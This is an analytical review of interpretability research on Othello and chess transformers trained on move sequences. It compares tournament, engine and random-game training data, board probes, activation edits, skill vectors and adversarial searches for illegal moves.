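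A simpler control would be to train on a set of random games cut down to the size of the championship set, which would separate the effect of the kind of play from that of the number of games. gjm regretted that Li and colleagues had not tried this.

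## Othello: tournament games against randomly generated games

The two sets of Othello games differ in size as well as in kind, and Li and colleagues describe them as a contrast between quality and quantity. They collected 140,526 tournament games from two websites and used 80% of them, about 112,400, for training. For the random set, they generated 20 million training games and almost 3.8 million validation games. They trained the same eight-layer transformer architecture on each set. The network trained on random games did far better on nearly every test, but it also had about 178 times as many training games.

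### How the random games were random

Li and colleagues state that they made the random games by "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree". Each branch of this tree is a legal move and each leaf is a complete game, so the phrase implies that all complete games are equally likely. Nanda and colleagues, who studied the same network, instead say that each move was chosen uniformly from the legal ones, a procedure that produces different data.

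Suppose a position allows two moves, A and B, and that 99 complete games continue from A but only one from B. A program that picks moves uniformly plays each of them half the time, while a program that picks leaves uniformly plays A 99% of the time. In general, the leaf-picking program plays move $a$ after history $s$ with probability

$$\frac{N(sa)}{N(s)},$$

where $N$ counts the complete games that begin with a given sequence. Legal moves that leave the players few choices would then be about as rare as bad moves are in tournament play, and a model would lose little by treating them as illegal. Perfect prediction would still depend on the world state, since the number of possible continuations depends only on the position. But a list of the legal moves would no longer be enough.

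The lengths of the random games show that they almost certainly come from random legal play in the usual sense, where each move is chosen uniformly from the legal ones, and not from uniform sampling of the game tree's leaves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the shortest of the 23,796,010 random games has nine moves, the fewest in which an Othello game can end. Only about three million legal sequences of nine moves exist, while the tree would have about $10^{35}$ leaves even if players had only five choices a turn for fifty turns. Uniform sampling of leaves would therefore have a chance of less than one in $10^{20}$ of producing even one nine-move game in a set this large. If a program picks each move at random, a particular nine-move game should turn up about once every few million games, so a set this large should contain some.

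### Legal predictions and readable boards

The table shows the main results for the two networks. The last three rows come from Vafa and colleagues, who tested the networks that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Measure | Untrained | Tournament games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest linear-probe error | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Lowest nonlinear-probe error | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
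| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

An error rate of 5.17% amounts to about three illegal top predictions in a sixty-move game. The random-play network makes about one such error in every 170 games. Memorization can't explain its low error rate, because another network did almost as well after training on random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves.

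The probes show that the tournament network represents the board to some extent. At its best layer, the fourth, a nonlinear probe misreads 9.4% of the squares, or about six of 64, compared with about one for the random-play network and sixteen for an untrained one. The probe's error falls steadily in the random-play network, from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, but in the tournament network it rises again after the fourth layer, to 12.4%. The later layers may lose some detail about the board because they represent information about good moves instead, but the probes alone can't confirm this.

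Li and colleagues repeated the probe experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations were no more than 0.1 percentage points. This rules out chance in the probes as the cause of the gap, but not chance in the training of the two networks. The probes also had to label discs as black or white. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can recover the board from the random-play network when discs are labelled as the mover's or the opponent's instead. They did not study the tournament network, so part of the gap could come from the choice of labels.

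When Li and colleagues edited the random-play network's internal representation of the board, the average error was 0.12 moves on positions that legal play can reach. On 1,000 positions that legal play can't reach, the error was lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 without an edit. The edits worked best when they began at the fourth layer and continued to the last. Starting later left too few layers to compute new moves from the altered board, and starting earlier disrupted layers that hadn't yet formed a reliable board.

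This score would be a poor test of the tournament network. The score compares the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board, which makes sense when the network should give all legal moves about the same probability. A network trained to predict expert moves could rank an illegal move above a terrible legal one even if the edit worked.

Li and colleagues compared the two networks using latent saliency maps. They take the move a network rates most probable in a position, change the represented state of one square at a time, and record how far the move's probability falls. For the random-play network, the squares with a large effect are almost exactly those that make the move legal. For the tournament network, these squares usually matter too, but so do many others. We would expect this if predicting skilled play depends on more of the board than legality does.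 But the maps cover only a few positions, and the edits rely on a probe that makes more than five times as many errors on the tournament network, so some of the additional squares may be noise.

### Shared positions and forced detours

The compression scores suggest a much larger difference. The tournament network scores 0.00, no better than an untrained one. It failed on almost every pair of openings that led to the same board, while the random-play network passed 98% of the time. Taken at face value, this means the tournament network doesn't detect when two openings lead to the same board, which is hard to reconcile with a probe that reads more than 90% of its board correctly.

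The strictness of the test is part of the explanation. A pair of openings must pass on 30 sampled continuations, each running to the end of the game. If fifty moves remain, the pair faces 1,500 checks, and a single move below the 1% probability threshold fails it. If failures were independent, a network that failed only 0.5% of these checks would pass with a probability of $0.995^{1500}$, or about 0.0005. When ten moves are legal, the random-play network should give each a probability of about 10%, well above the threshold. In tournament play, the probabilities of legal moves range from near certainty to almost nothing, so many will be close to 1%.

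The same threshold lowers the tournament network's distinction scores. Vafa and colleagues find the true separating continuations by playing random legal moves, and the network gets credit for one only if it gives every move in it a probability above 1% after the appropriate history. A network trained on tournament games gives bad moves low probabilities, so it will miss many of these continuations even if it represents the position of every disc correctly. The threshold also lowers precision, since a move may be strong on one board and legal but terrible on another. The network would then put the move above the threshold only on the first board, which counts as separating the boards even though the move is legal on both.

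A detour test avoids this problem because it uses only the top prediction. The network plays a game by choosing its most probable move each turn, but with some probability Vafa and colleagues replace that move with another legal one. They count the games in which the network never attempts an illegal move. Without detours, both networks play only legal games. When 1% of the moves are replaced at random, 66% of the tournament network's games remain legal, and when 10% are replaced, only 5% do. At least 97% of the random-play network's games remain legal, even when half of the moves are replaced. The results are nearly the same when the replacement is the legal move that the network ranks lowest.

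The tournament network's perfect score without detours is a bit suspicious. The network predicts an illegal move at 5.17% of steps, so if errors were independent, only about 4% of sixty-move games would be free of them. It probably does better because it is following its own top-ranked moves. If every run starts from an empty list of moves, it will play the same game each time. At a detour rate of 1%, about 55% of sixty-move games contain no detour, so the 66% that stay legal include only about a quarter of the games with at least one detour.

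These results are good evidence that the tournament network breaks down when play leaves familiar lines, but weaker evidence about why. A random detour takes this network out of distribution, whereas the other network was trained on random moves. Li and colleagues had also already found a 500-fold difference between the two networks in illegal predictions and a fivefold difference in probe error, contrary to Vafa and colleagues' argument that earlier measures had shown them performing similarly.

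### Matching the number of games

Yuan and Søgaard nearly ran the control that gjm wanted. They trained seven architectures (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on different amounts of both kinds of data. They tested two versions of each, one with earlier training on language and one without. The table gives the range of illegal top predictions across the seven versions without language training.

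| Training games | Tournament | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8% | 35.6–73.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 23.7–37.8% |
| About 112,600 (all tournament games) | 3.6–5.7% | not tested |
| 200,000 | not tested | 13.6–21.2% |
| 2 million | not tested | 7.7–16.3% |
| All random games | not tested | below 0.1% |

When the numbers of games are equal, training on tournament data usually gives a lower rate of illegal moves. With 20,000 games, this was true of all 14 versions. Even two million random games left every version with a higher error rate than about 112,600 tournament games did. Random games give a lower error rate only with the full set of more than 20 million. The gap between 5.17% and 0.01% therefore depends on the number of random games, and does not show that a random game is more useful for learning legality than a tournament game.

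Yuan and Søgaard test each model on games of the kind it was trained on, so this result doesn't mean that tournament games teach the rules better. Tournament games share openings and standard replies. A model can score well on them by predicting one popular move, which will nearly always be legal, so a shortcut or a partial representation of the board can be enough. Random games depart from any familiar sequence within a few moves. A fairer comparison would test both models on the same move histories, including some from each source. The detour test does something like this, but only for the two original networks, which had unequal training sets.

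The amount of training may be another confound. For GPT-2 without language training, going from 200,000 to two million random games reduces the error rate only from 13.6% to 10.4%, but the next tenfold increase takes it below 0.1%. BART's error rate rises over the first of these increases, from 14.2% to 16.3%. Yuan and Søgaard used default training settings. If those fixed the number of passes through the data, the larger sets also gave the models many more weight updates. A model might need a certain number of updates before it tracks the board well, in which case the number of distinct games would matter less than it seems.

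Their experiment also leaves open whether tournament and random games produce equally good board representations when the datasets are the same size. Yuan and Søgaard look for a linear map that aligns one model's activations with another's, rather than probing for discs. For models trained on 20,000 games, the similarities range from 69% to 96% with tournament data and from 73% to 97% with random data, and neither source is consistently higher. They interpret the high similarities as evidence that these models learn the Othello board, but two models could also align well because both represent the last move and the stage of the game. After training on 20,000 random games, many of these models still predicted illegal moves more than a quarter of the time, so what they share may not be an accurate representation of the board.

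To separate the effect of the number of games from the effect of how they were played, researchers could train one model on random games and another on the same number of skilled games, give both the same number of updates, and probe them on the same positions. There are not 20 million tournament games available, but a game engine could generate that many skilled games.

### How the random-play network works out the board

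The random-play network represents the board more accurately than any other network in these experiments, but it doesn't seem to compute the board the way a programmer might, by starting from the opening position and updating it after each move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer can't repeat a step like this indefinitely. It would need about sixty layers for a sixty-move game, and this network has eight.

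Nanda and colleagues traced some of what the network does instead. After the first layer's attention step, which gathers information from earlier moves, a linear probe can already distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. This is relatively easy because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Some attention heads, the units that gather this information, attend only to the mover's own earlier moves, while others attend only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move turned over. When Nanda and colleagues removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions mostly changed to match the altered board, with an average error of 0.486 moves, compared with 1.686 without the edit. The probe's accuracy on the full board rises gradually, from about 91% at the earliest layer they probed to 99.6% near the end of the network.

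*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) concludes that the network computes the board state with many local heuristics. One such heuristic might mark the disc on B4 as captured when a player has just moved to A4 and already has a disc on C4. A network that relies on these heuristics, instead of one rule that applies everywhere on the board, may have to learn the same pattern again for every other row, column and diagonal.

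Coverage would then matter because the network would need examples of each local pattern. If we count every playable square, direction and number of trapped discs, a move can capture a line of discs in 960 ways. Twenty million random games contain about 1.2 billion moves, and each move captures at least one line, so each pattern has more than a million examples on average. The tournament set averages about 7,000 per pattern, presumably spread unevenly because strong players avoid some moves. On this account, both the number of games and the kind of play could affect how complete the collection of heuristics becomes.

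Scarce examples can't be the whole explanation, though. Yuan and Søgaard's models still chose illegal moves around 10% of the time after training on two million random games, which provide about 125,000 examples per pattern. Learning to combine the heuristics may take longer than learning each one.

The heuristics are consistent with the evidence for a world state. A network can assemble an accurate board from hundreds of special cases and then use it to predict moves, as the successful interventions suggest. But the heuristics make it less safe to assume that the network would handle a pattern absent from its training data.

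### Random games under two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules but kept the play random. They generated 20 million games for each of several Othello variants and trained eight-layer networks on either one variant or an equal mixture of two. Every variant contributes the same number of games, which avoids the problem of unequal dataset sizes, but the study doesn't compare random with skilled play.

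One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same starting position and test for a legal move as Othello, but a move flips only the two end discs of a trapped line. The same sequence of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The best prediction after such a sequence is an average of the two games' predictions, weighted by how likely each game is. If both games are equally likely and have ten legal moves each, a move that is legal in only one of them should get a probability of 5%.

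The mixed network comes close to this ideal. Chawla and colleagues score predictions on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect match with the correct probabilities. Mixing the games lowers the score only from 0.995 to 0.991 on Othello and from 0.988 to 0.983 on NoMidFlip. The network's board representations for the two games are also related, since a probe trained on one game can be used to edit the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own probe. The same holds for another variant in which captured discs disappear.

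A small part of the network distinguishes the two games. A component in the fourth layer responds to squares where the two games' boards would differ, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on. Chawla and colleagues changed the activity of this pathway on histories that are legal in both games, then measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one. Othello's share of that probability rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they pushed the activity towards Othello, and fell to 0.01 when they pushed it towards NoMidFlip. Training on mixed rules thus produced one shared representation, with a pathway that affects which rules the network applies.

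The variant with disappearing discs, DelFlank, is more informative about coverage. It starts from a different position and allows a move next to any disc of the mover's colour, so few of its games stay legal in Othello for long. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Othello after five moves, 19 after ten, and no more than about one after twelve. Longer move sequences that are legal in both games exist, but those in the mixed training data almost always come from Othello.

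On these histories, the fifth-layer probe for the DelFlank board is only about 67% accurate, while the probe for the Othello board is about 99% accurate. The DelFlank probe works well on ordinary DelFlank games, so the network can represent that game's boards in general. But even after training on 20 million random games, it doesn't do so reliably for histories that DelFlank play almost never produces. This is reasonable for predicting moves, because such a history is overwhelmingly likely to be Othello. Pushing the second layer's activations towards DelFlank raises the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, so the network keeps at least some ability to track this board but doesn't use it in a part of the game that the training data barely cover.

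## Chess: what move-only models learn from human and engine games

A shortage of skilled games limits the Othello comparison, but players have put billions of chess games online. Chess is therefore a better test of whether a model can learn the board from skilled play.

### Asking a model where a piece can go

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) tests how well a model tracks the board, without training a probe. It writes each move as two tokens, one for each square, so a move from f1 to b5 is f1 followed by b5. To test the model, it adds only the token f1 to a list of past moves. The model's most probable next token is then its prediction of where the piece on f1 will go. In one example, the piece is a white bishop. A prediction of g1 suggests that the model isn't tracking which piece is on f1, because bishops can't move sideways.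 A prediction of g2 suggests that it isn't tracking the white pawn on that square.

They trained 12-layer transformers on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games from Millionbase, a collection of high-quality games. They tested the models on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game, counting each player's move separately. In each position, the models had to predict a move for the piece the player actually moved and for another piece that could legally have moved, leaving out pawns. The table gives the share of legal predictions, then the number of errors of each kind for the piece that moved.

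| Training games | Legal, piece that moved | Legal, another piece | Wrong kind of move | Path blocked | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more games, the model almost stops moving bishops like rooks. The other errors fall more slowly, probably because avoiding them requires knowing the positions of several pieces at once. More games also meant more weight updates, the same possible confound as in Othello.

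Toshniwal and colleagues also trained models on games in which some moves, chosen at random, included a letter for the type of piece. They could then prompt a model with "N" for knight and have it predict a starting square. The model trained on 200,000 games named the square of a movable piece of the right type every time when the letter matched the piece that moved next in the game, and 99.6% of the time when it was for another type. The letters also helped the model trained on only 15,000 games predict destinations, raising the share of legal predictions from 74.0% to 88.4%. Nearly all of this gain came from fewer moves that the type of piece can't make, which suggests that the model had mainly failed to track which piece stood where.

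The lower scores for pieces that the player left alone are what we would expect if models learn little about bad moves from skilled games. Part of the gap arises because king moves are error-prone, and kings make up 32% of these prompts but only 13% of the others. But the gap remains when we compare pieces of the same type, though the counts are small. The model trained on 200,000 games sent a rook along a blocked path in 3 of 355 cases when the player had moved that rook, and in 17 of 267 when the player had not. For kings that were not already in check, the model chose a square under attack in 4 of 101 cases when the player had moved the king, and in 31 of 296 when the player had not.

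The model also ranks some illegal destinations above legal ones. For a piece with five legal destinations, for example, the test measures the share of the model's top five that are legal. This share averaged only 85.6%, even for the piece that moved.

To see how much the model relies on a long history, Toshniwal and colleagues restricted each layer to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. With 50,000 training games, the legality rate dropped from 92.9% to 86.0%, while an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 73.8%. The restricted transformer can still pass older information from layer to layer, so its drop probably understates the value of the full history. With 200,000 games, the reported drop is smaller, from 97.7% to 95.8%. The 95.8% figure is doubtful because all five scores for the restricted model are identical to those of another architecture, the Performer, whose error counts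 match the scores. The study does not break the scores down by move number, so these results don't show how accuracy changes as a game gets longer.

### Human games and engine games

Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the tournament Othello network had seen too few games. He tried two larger sources of chess games. The first was 16 million human games from the Lichess server, mostly between players with Elo ratings (the usual measure of playing strength) from about 1500 to 1900. For the second, he had the engine Stockfish play 5 million games, with White always at a superhuman 3200 and Black anywhere from 1300 to 3200.

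His models read games one character at a time in the standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This notation names the piece and its destination but usually omits the starting square, so a model has to work out whether any knight can reach f3. The 16-layer models gave these results:

| Training games | Legality rate | Squares that a linear probe reads correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0% | 70.6% |
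| Lichess | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Stockfish | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Training on superhuman engine games therefore produced a board representation at least as readable as training on amateur games did, and with fewer games. Each model trained on 60 billion characters. The probe misreads about one square per position for the Lichess model and one square every two positions for the Stockfish model.

This is good evidence that training on skilled play can produce a board representation that a probe can read, but weak evidence that engine games are the better source. Karvonen reports only one model of this size for each source and does not say whether the two probes were tested on the same games. The boards in engine games may simply be easier to read. The Stockfish set also includes a small share of games against a program that moves at random, which would add positions that two strong players never reach.

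The paper that followed, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), covers only the Lichess games. In new runs, the probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in a 16-layer model and 99.1% in an 8-layer one, against about 75% in untrained copies. As in Othello, accuracy depends on how the pieces are labeled. In the earlier post, a probe for white and black pieces reached only 86%, far below one for the mover's and the opponent's pieces. Memorization can't explain the results, because by the twentieth move, none of 100 sampled games that the model played matched a game in the training set.

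### Deleting a piece from the model's board

To test whether the predictions depend on this board, Karvonen took 5,000 positions and, in each, found the piece the model was about to move. He then subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square from the activations and checked whether the model's next moves were legal on a board without the piece.

Before the edit, only 40.5% of the 16-layer model's sampled moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit also made the model treat the missing piece's square as empty. The share of moves that were legal on the *original* board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, so at least 6.6% of the moves after the edit were legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen landing on the square the piece occupied on the original board. Merely discouraging the model from moving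 that piece could have raised the score, but it would not explain these moves.

The edit is crude and also blurred the model's representation of where other pawns were. The 8% of moves that were still illegal could come from this damage or from flaws in the model's own representation of the board. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each move, about 98% of moves were legal, but that figure is optimistic because the search selected strengths by their success.

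The edit's effect depends heavily on the layer. In the 8-layer model, editing only the fifth layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. Editing only the last layer made 42.5% legal, barely above the 41.0% without an edit. By the last layer, the model has presumably finished using the board to choose a move. This may help explain why Balogh and Jelasity, who probe the last layer, find that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their chess models.

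A later preprint, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), repeats the approach with 94 million Lichess games and a 12-layer transformer. Its edits with linear probes succeed 88% of the time, measured by the probability the model gives to legal moves. The best layers for editing come earlier than the best ones for reading the board. The result strengthens the case that human games are enough, but the preprint doesn't compare them with another source.

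### Why a model of human games infers the players' strength

In games between players of mixed strength, each player's strength is a hidden variable that helps to predict the next move. Suppose that half of the players are strong and choose the better of two moves 90% of the time, while the rest choose between them at random. A model that makes the same prediction for every player minimizes its loss by giving the better move a probability of 70%, for an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives it 90% for strong players and 50% for the rest has an average loss of 0.51 nats.

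The model can infer a player's strength from earlier moves. Suppose strong players make the good choice 90% of the time and weak players 50%. Each good choice then multiplies the odds that a player is strong by 1.8, so five in a row raise the probability from 50% to 95%. Each bad choice divides the odds by five. Under random legal play, every player chooses the same way, so inferring strength from earlier moves would not help the model predict the next one.

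Karvonen trained a linear probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish White players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer model and 69.3% accurate on an untrained copy. Predicting the exact rating was harder. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained model, in data where most players have similar ratings. Skill was easiest to read at the last layer, and the board in the middle-to-late layers. Karvonen suggests that the model first computes the board and candidate moves, then uses its estimate of skill to choose among them.

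To test this estimate, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the resulting skill vector to the 16-layer model's activations raised its score against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300, from 69.6% to 72.3% (a draw counts as half a win). Subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%. Over 98% of moves remained legal, so the model still mostly followed the rules but played worse chess.

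Players may reach the same position through sensible moves in one game and blunders in another. The legal continuations are the same, but the likely ones differ because the moves reflect the players' skill. A model that predicts human games well should therefore distinguish the two histories. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* nevertheless reports that its model's activations depend on the position and not on the path to it. This could be consistent with the finding that models infer skill if information about skill takes up only a small part of the activations.

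Newer models receive the rating directly, which makes it easier to see what changes with skill. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 represents a rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play. A rating of 1500, for example, is 70% the weak-play vector and 30% the strong-play vector. But Maia-3 also receives the contents of all 64 squares, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the board from moves.

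*Playing Dumb* (2026) probes another skill-conditioned model for features such as king safety and control of squares. Probes fitted and tested at the same skill level are about 96% accurate, and those tested at a different level average about 95.5%. Accuracy stays near 93% even when probes fitted at the highest level are tested at the lowest. This model therefore represents the position in nearly the same way across skill levels.

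### Games that begin with random moves

Karvonen also made his models play from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table shows their scores against the same weak Stockfish.

| Model and start | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
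| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

If random openings only made games more even, the scores would move towards 50%, not down to 16.7%. The models may be losing track of the board out-of-distribution. Karvonen proposes another explanation, that people who open with ten random moves each are probably terrible at chess, so a good predictor should forecast terrible moves from then on. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. This is weak evidence on its own, because the probe had only two possible answers and had not been trained on such games. The recovery from 16.7% to 43.2% is much stronger evidence, because an edit is unlikely to improve a model's chess by accident.

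The edit restores only about half of the lost strength. In a blog post on these experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen leaves open whether the other half stays lost because the edit is crude or because the model fails to generalize. Board-probe accuracy on the random-start games would help to settle this, but the paper does not report it. Weaker play alone doesn't show that the model represents the board less accurately, because a model can represent every piece's position correctly and still predict a bad move.

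### The missing comparison with random games

Neither study includes a model trained on random games, so neither can show whether training on skilled play produces a worse board representation than training on random games would. Random games may produce a board no better than the 99.6% accurate one, or they may produce one with similar overall accuracy but far fewer errors in unusual positions. The tests of legality and board accuracy also use positions from ordinary games, where a gap in coverage would be hardest to notice.

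Karvonen's success also doesn't show that a lack of games caused the tournament Othello network's problems. Besides the number of games, he changed the game, the notation and the probe's labels. Lichess games are also more varied than tournament games, because amateurs play many moves that experts would avoid.

*Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, addresses part of this gap with a separate test set of random legal play. But it trains models to track the board directly, so it can't show what they would learn from predicting moves. Balogh and Jelasity make a more direct comparison by reusing Millionbase and Karvonen's games alongside random ones.

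## Chess: random games against skilled games under adversarial testing

Unlike the earlier chess studies, Balogh and Jelasity compared the same network trained on random games and on skilled games, including one dataset of each kind with 500,000 games. Probes identified the pieces more accurately in models trained on skilled games, and an opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves succeeded less often against the larger of these models. These results seem to contradict the Othello pattern, but much of the advantage against the opponent depends on how the test games begin and end.

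### The datasets and the readable board

The networks are GPT-2 transformers with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three of the six datasets contain random games. The other three contain skilled games, one from Millionbase and two from the Stockfish and Lichess games that Karvonen had used. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, one for each combination of dataset and four training objectives. The table covers the six models with ordinary next-token training. It counts each player's move separately, and piece accuracy excludes empty squares that the probe also classifies as empty.

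| Training games | Average moves per game | Legality rate | Piece accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 97 | 96.34% | 60% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 75 | 96.40% | 75% |
| Random, 2 million | 97 | 99.14% | 79% |
| Random, 10 million | 97 | 99.86% | 88% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 81 | 99.77% | 89% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 70 | 99.85% | 92% |

With 500,000 games of each kind, the board is clearly easier to read from a model trained on skilled games than from one trained on random games, even though the random set contains more moves (48 million against 37 million). At the largest sizes, the difference nearly disappears.

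These figures come from different positions for each model, because each was tested on new games of the kind it trained on. Skilled players leave many pieces on familiar squares, so a probe can predict some of them without any information from the model. Random games also last longer, and probe accuracy falls as a game goes on. Probing an untrained network on both kinds of game would show how much of the gap comes from the positions themselves.

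The random games are also a somewhat unusual sample of random play, because Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves from all six datasets. *Chess-World-Model* notes that random games tend to run longer than human ones, so this filter probably removed many random games. Those that remain reached checkmate, stalemate or another draw within 150 moves, so moves that lead to an early finish are more common in the data than in unfiltered random legal play.

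### An opponent that searches for illegal replies

There are too many legal histories to check whether a model is sound on all of them, so Balogh and Jelasity search for counterexamples. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is sound, but repeating the search from many openings gives a rough measure of how easy it is to make each model fail.

Each search begins with one of 1,000 openings of ten moves, taken from the model's own training data. An attacking program then plays White and the model plays Black. Before each move, the program lists all of White's legal moves. It adds each candidate $a$ to the history $s$ and computes

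$$\max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa),$$

the probability that the model would give to its most probable illegal reply $b$. The program plays the candidate with the highest value. If one move would raise an illegal reply to 30% and another would raise it only to 5%, it plays the first. The model answers with its most probable move, and the game continues until the model's answer is illegal or the game ends by the rules. Since the attacker itself plays only legal moves, every failure is a true counterexample to soundness.

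This attack succeeds in 97% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, but in only about 39% against the Lichess model. A variant that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies succeeds in at least 99% of games against the Millionbase model and all three random-play models, 64% against the Stockfish model and 48% against the Lichess model, so none of the models is sound. A second set of models, built with the newer LLaMA architecture, ranks in much the same order. The original attack succeeds in 98% of games against the largest random-play model in that set and 66% against the Lichess model.

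How often the Lichess model fails depends heavily on its opponent. An opponent that plays random legal moves makes it fail in only 11% of games. The detour attack of Vafa and colleagues, which plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, makes it fail in about 6%. Someone who used only these weaker tests would greatly overestimate how sound the model is.

Part of the skilled models' advantage probably comes from concentrating probability on fewer moves. Suppose that twenty moves are legal and a model of random play gives each about 5%. An illegal move then needs only 6% to become the top prediction. If a model of skilled play gives one strong move 60%, an illegal move with a probability of 30% is still not the top prediction. Because the test checks only the top prediction, the skilled model can pass while putting far more probability on illegal moves than a random-play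 model that fails.

When the models instead sample each token from the four most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, the attack's success rate against the Lichess model rises from about 39% to 65%. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it hardly changes (96%). Much of the Lichess model's resistance therefore depends on always taking the most probable token.

### Wrong endings and long games

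A model also fails if it predicts the end marker while the game can still continue. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the main attack produced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a wrong ending in 50.2%. If every failure of the Lichess model were an illegal move, its illegal-move rate would be about 39%, not far below 44.5%. But the attack stops at the first failure, so some games with a wrong ending might otherwise have produced an illegal move later.

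One way to allow for this is to count illegal moves per reply instead of per game, as the table does for games against an opponent that plays random legal moves. The last column shows the share of games with an illegal move divided by the average number of replies, which is half the number of moves.

| Training games | Games with a failure | Average moves | Illegal move | Wrong ending | Illegal moves per 1,000 replies |
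|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 95.4% | 79 | 60.9% | 25.1% | 15.4 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 82.3% | 65 | 72.4% | 3.5% | 22.1 |
| Random, 10 million | 67.3% | 107 | 9.3% | 16.4% | 1.7 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 14.9% | 52 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 4.7 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 10.7% | 50 | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.9 |

The Lichess model and the model trained on 10 million random games make illegal moves in about the same share of their replies, although the Lichess model looks six times as reliable when measured by failed games. The Stockfish model makes illegal moves in a larger share of its replies. When each model is trained on 500,000 games, the random-play model makes fewer illegal moves.

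Game length explains some of the difference. The Lichess model's games average only about 50 moves. Nearly 90% of them contain no failure, so those games must have ended by the rules, presumably because a model that imitates competent players soon checkmates an opponent that moves at random. A model of random play has not learned to win, so its games last twice as long and it has twice as many chances to fail.

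The rates of illegal moves and wrong endings don't add up to the total failure rate. For the model trained on 10 million random games, they account for only 26 of the 67 percentage points, and Balogh and Jelasity don't explain the rest. The gap is largest for the models whose games last longest, so the breakdown may leave out failures after move 150, the length of the longest training game. If that explanation is wrong, the rates in the last column are too low, especially for the models with the longest games.

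A random opponent also produces positions that resemble the random training games, which favours the models trained on them. Balogh and Jelasity tested a much easier opponent as well, which always plays the legal move to which the model assigns the highest probability. Against this opponent, the model trained on 10 million random games makes about 2.6 illegal moves per 1,000 replies, compared with 1.2 for the Stockfish model and 0.7 for the Lichess model. So with the larger training sets, each kind of training does better on play that resembles it. At 500,000 games, the random-play model makes fewer illegal moves against this opponent too, 12 per 1,000 compared with 20.

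Wrong endings are harder to interpret for human games. About 70% of the Lichess games and 94% of the Millionbase games stop before the rules require it, mostly because a player resigns after a blunder. Against the friendly opponent, the Lichess model fails in 28.7% of games, and wrong endings account for 21.2 of those percentage points. Many of these may be reasonable predictions that a human would resign, which the test counts as errors.

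The random games all end by the rules, so resignation can't explain why models trained on them wrongly predict the end of a game. These models are better at recognising real endings than the models trained on skilled games. Balogh and Jelasity gave each model 11,000 unseen games that end in checkmate or stalemate, and counted a success only if the model predicted the end marker after the final move and not before. The model trained on 10 million random games succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 31% for the Lichess model and 25% for the Stockfish model. The Stockfish games never stop early either, so early stops can't be the only reason that models trained on skilled games do worse on this test.

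### Starting from random openings

The openings in the main test come from each model's own training data, so the Lichess model always starts in a familiar position. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model looks sound because its moves keep returning the game to lines like those in its training data. To test this, they replaced the openings with random sequences of legal moves that don't appear in the training set. The table gives the share of games in which the Lichess model fails.

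| Opponent | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for illegal replies | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Plays random legal moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Plays the model's top legal move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

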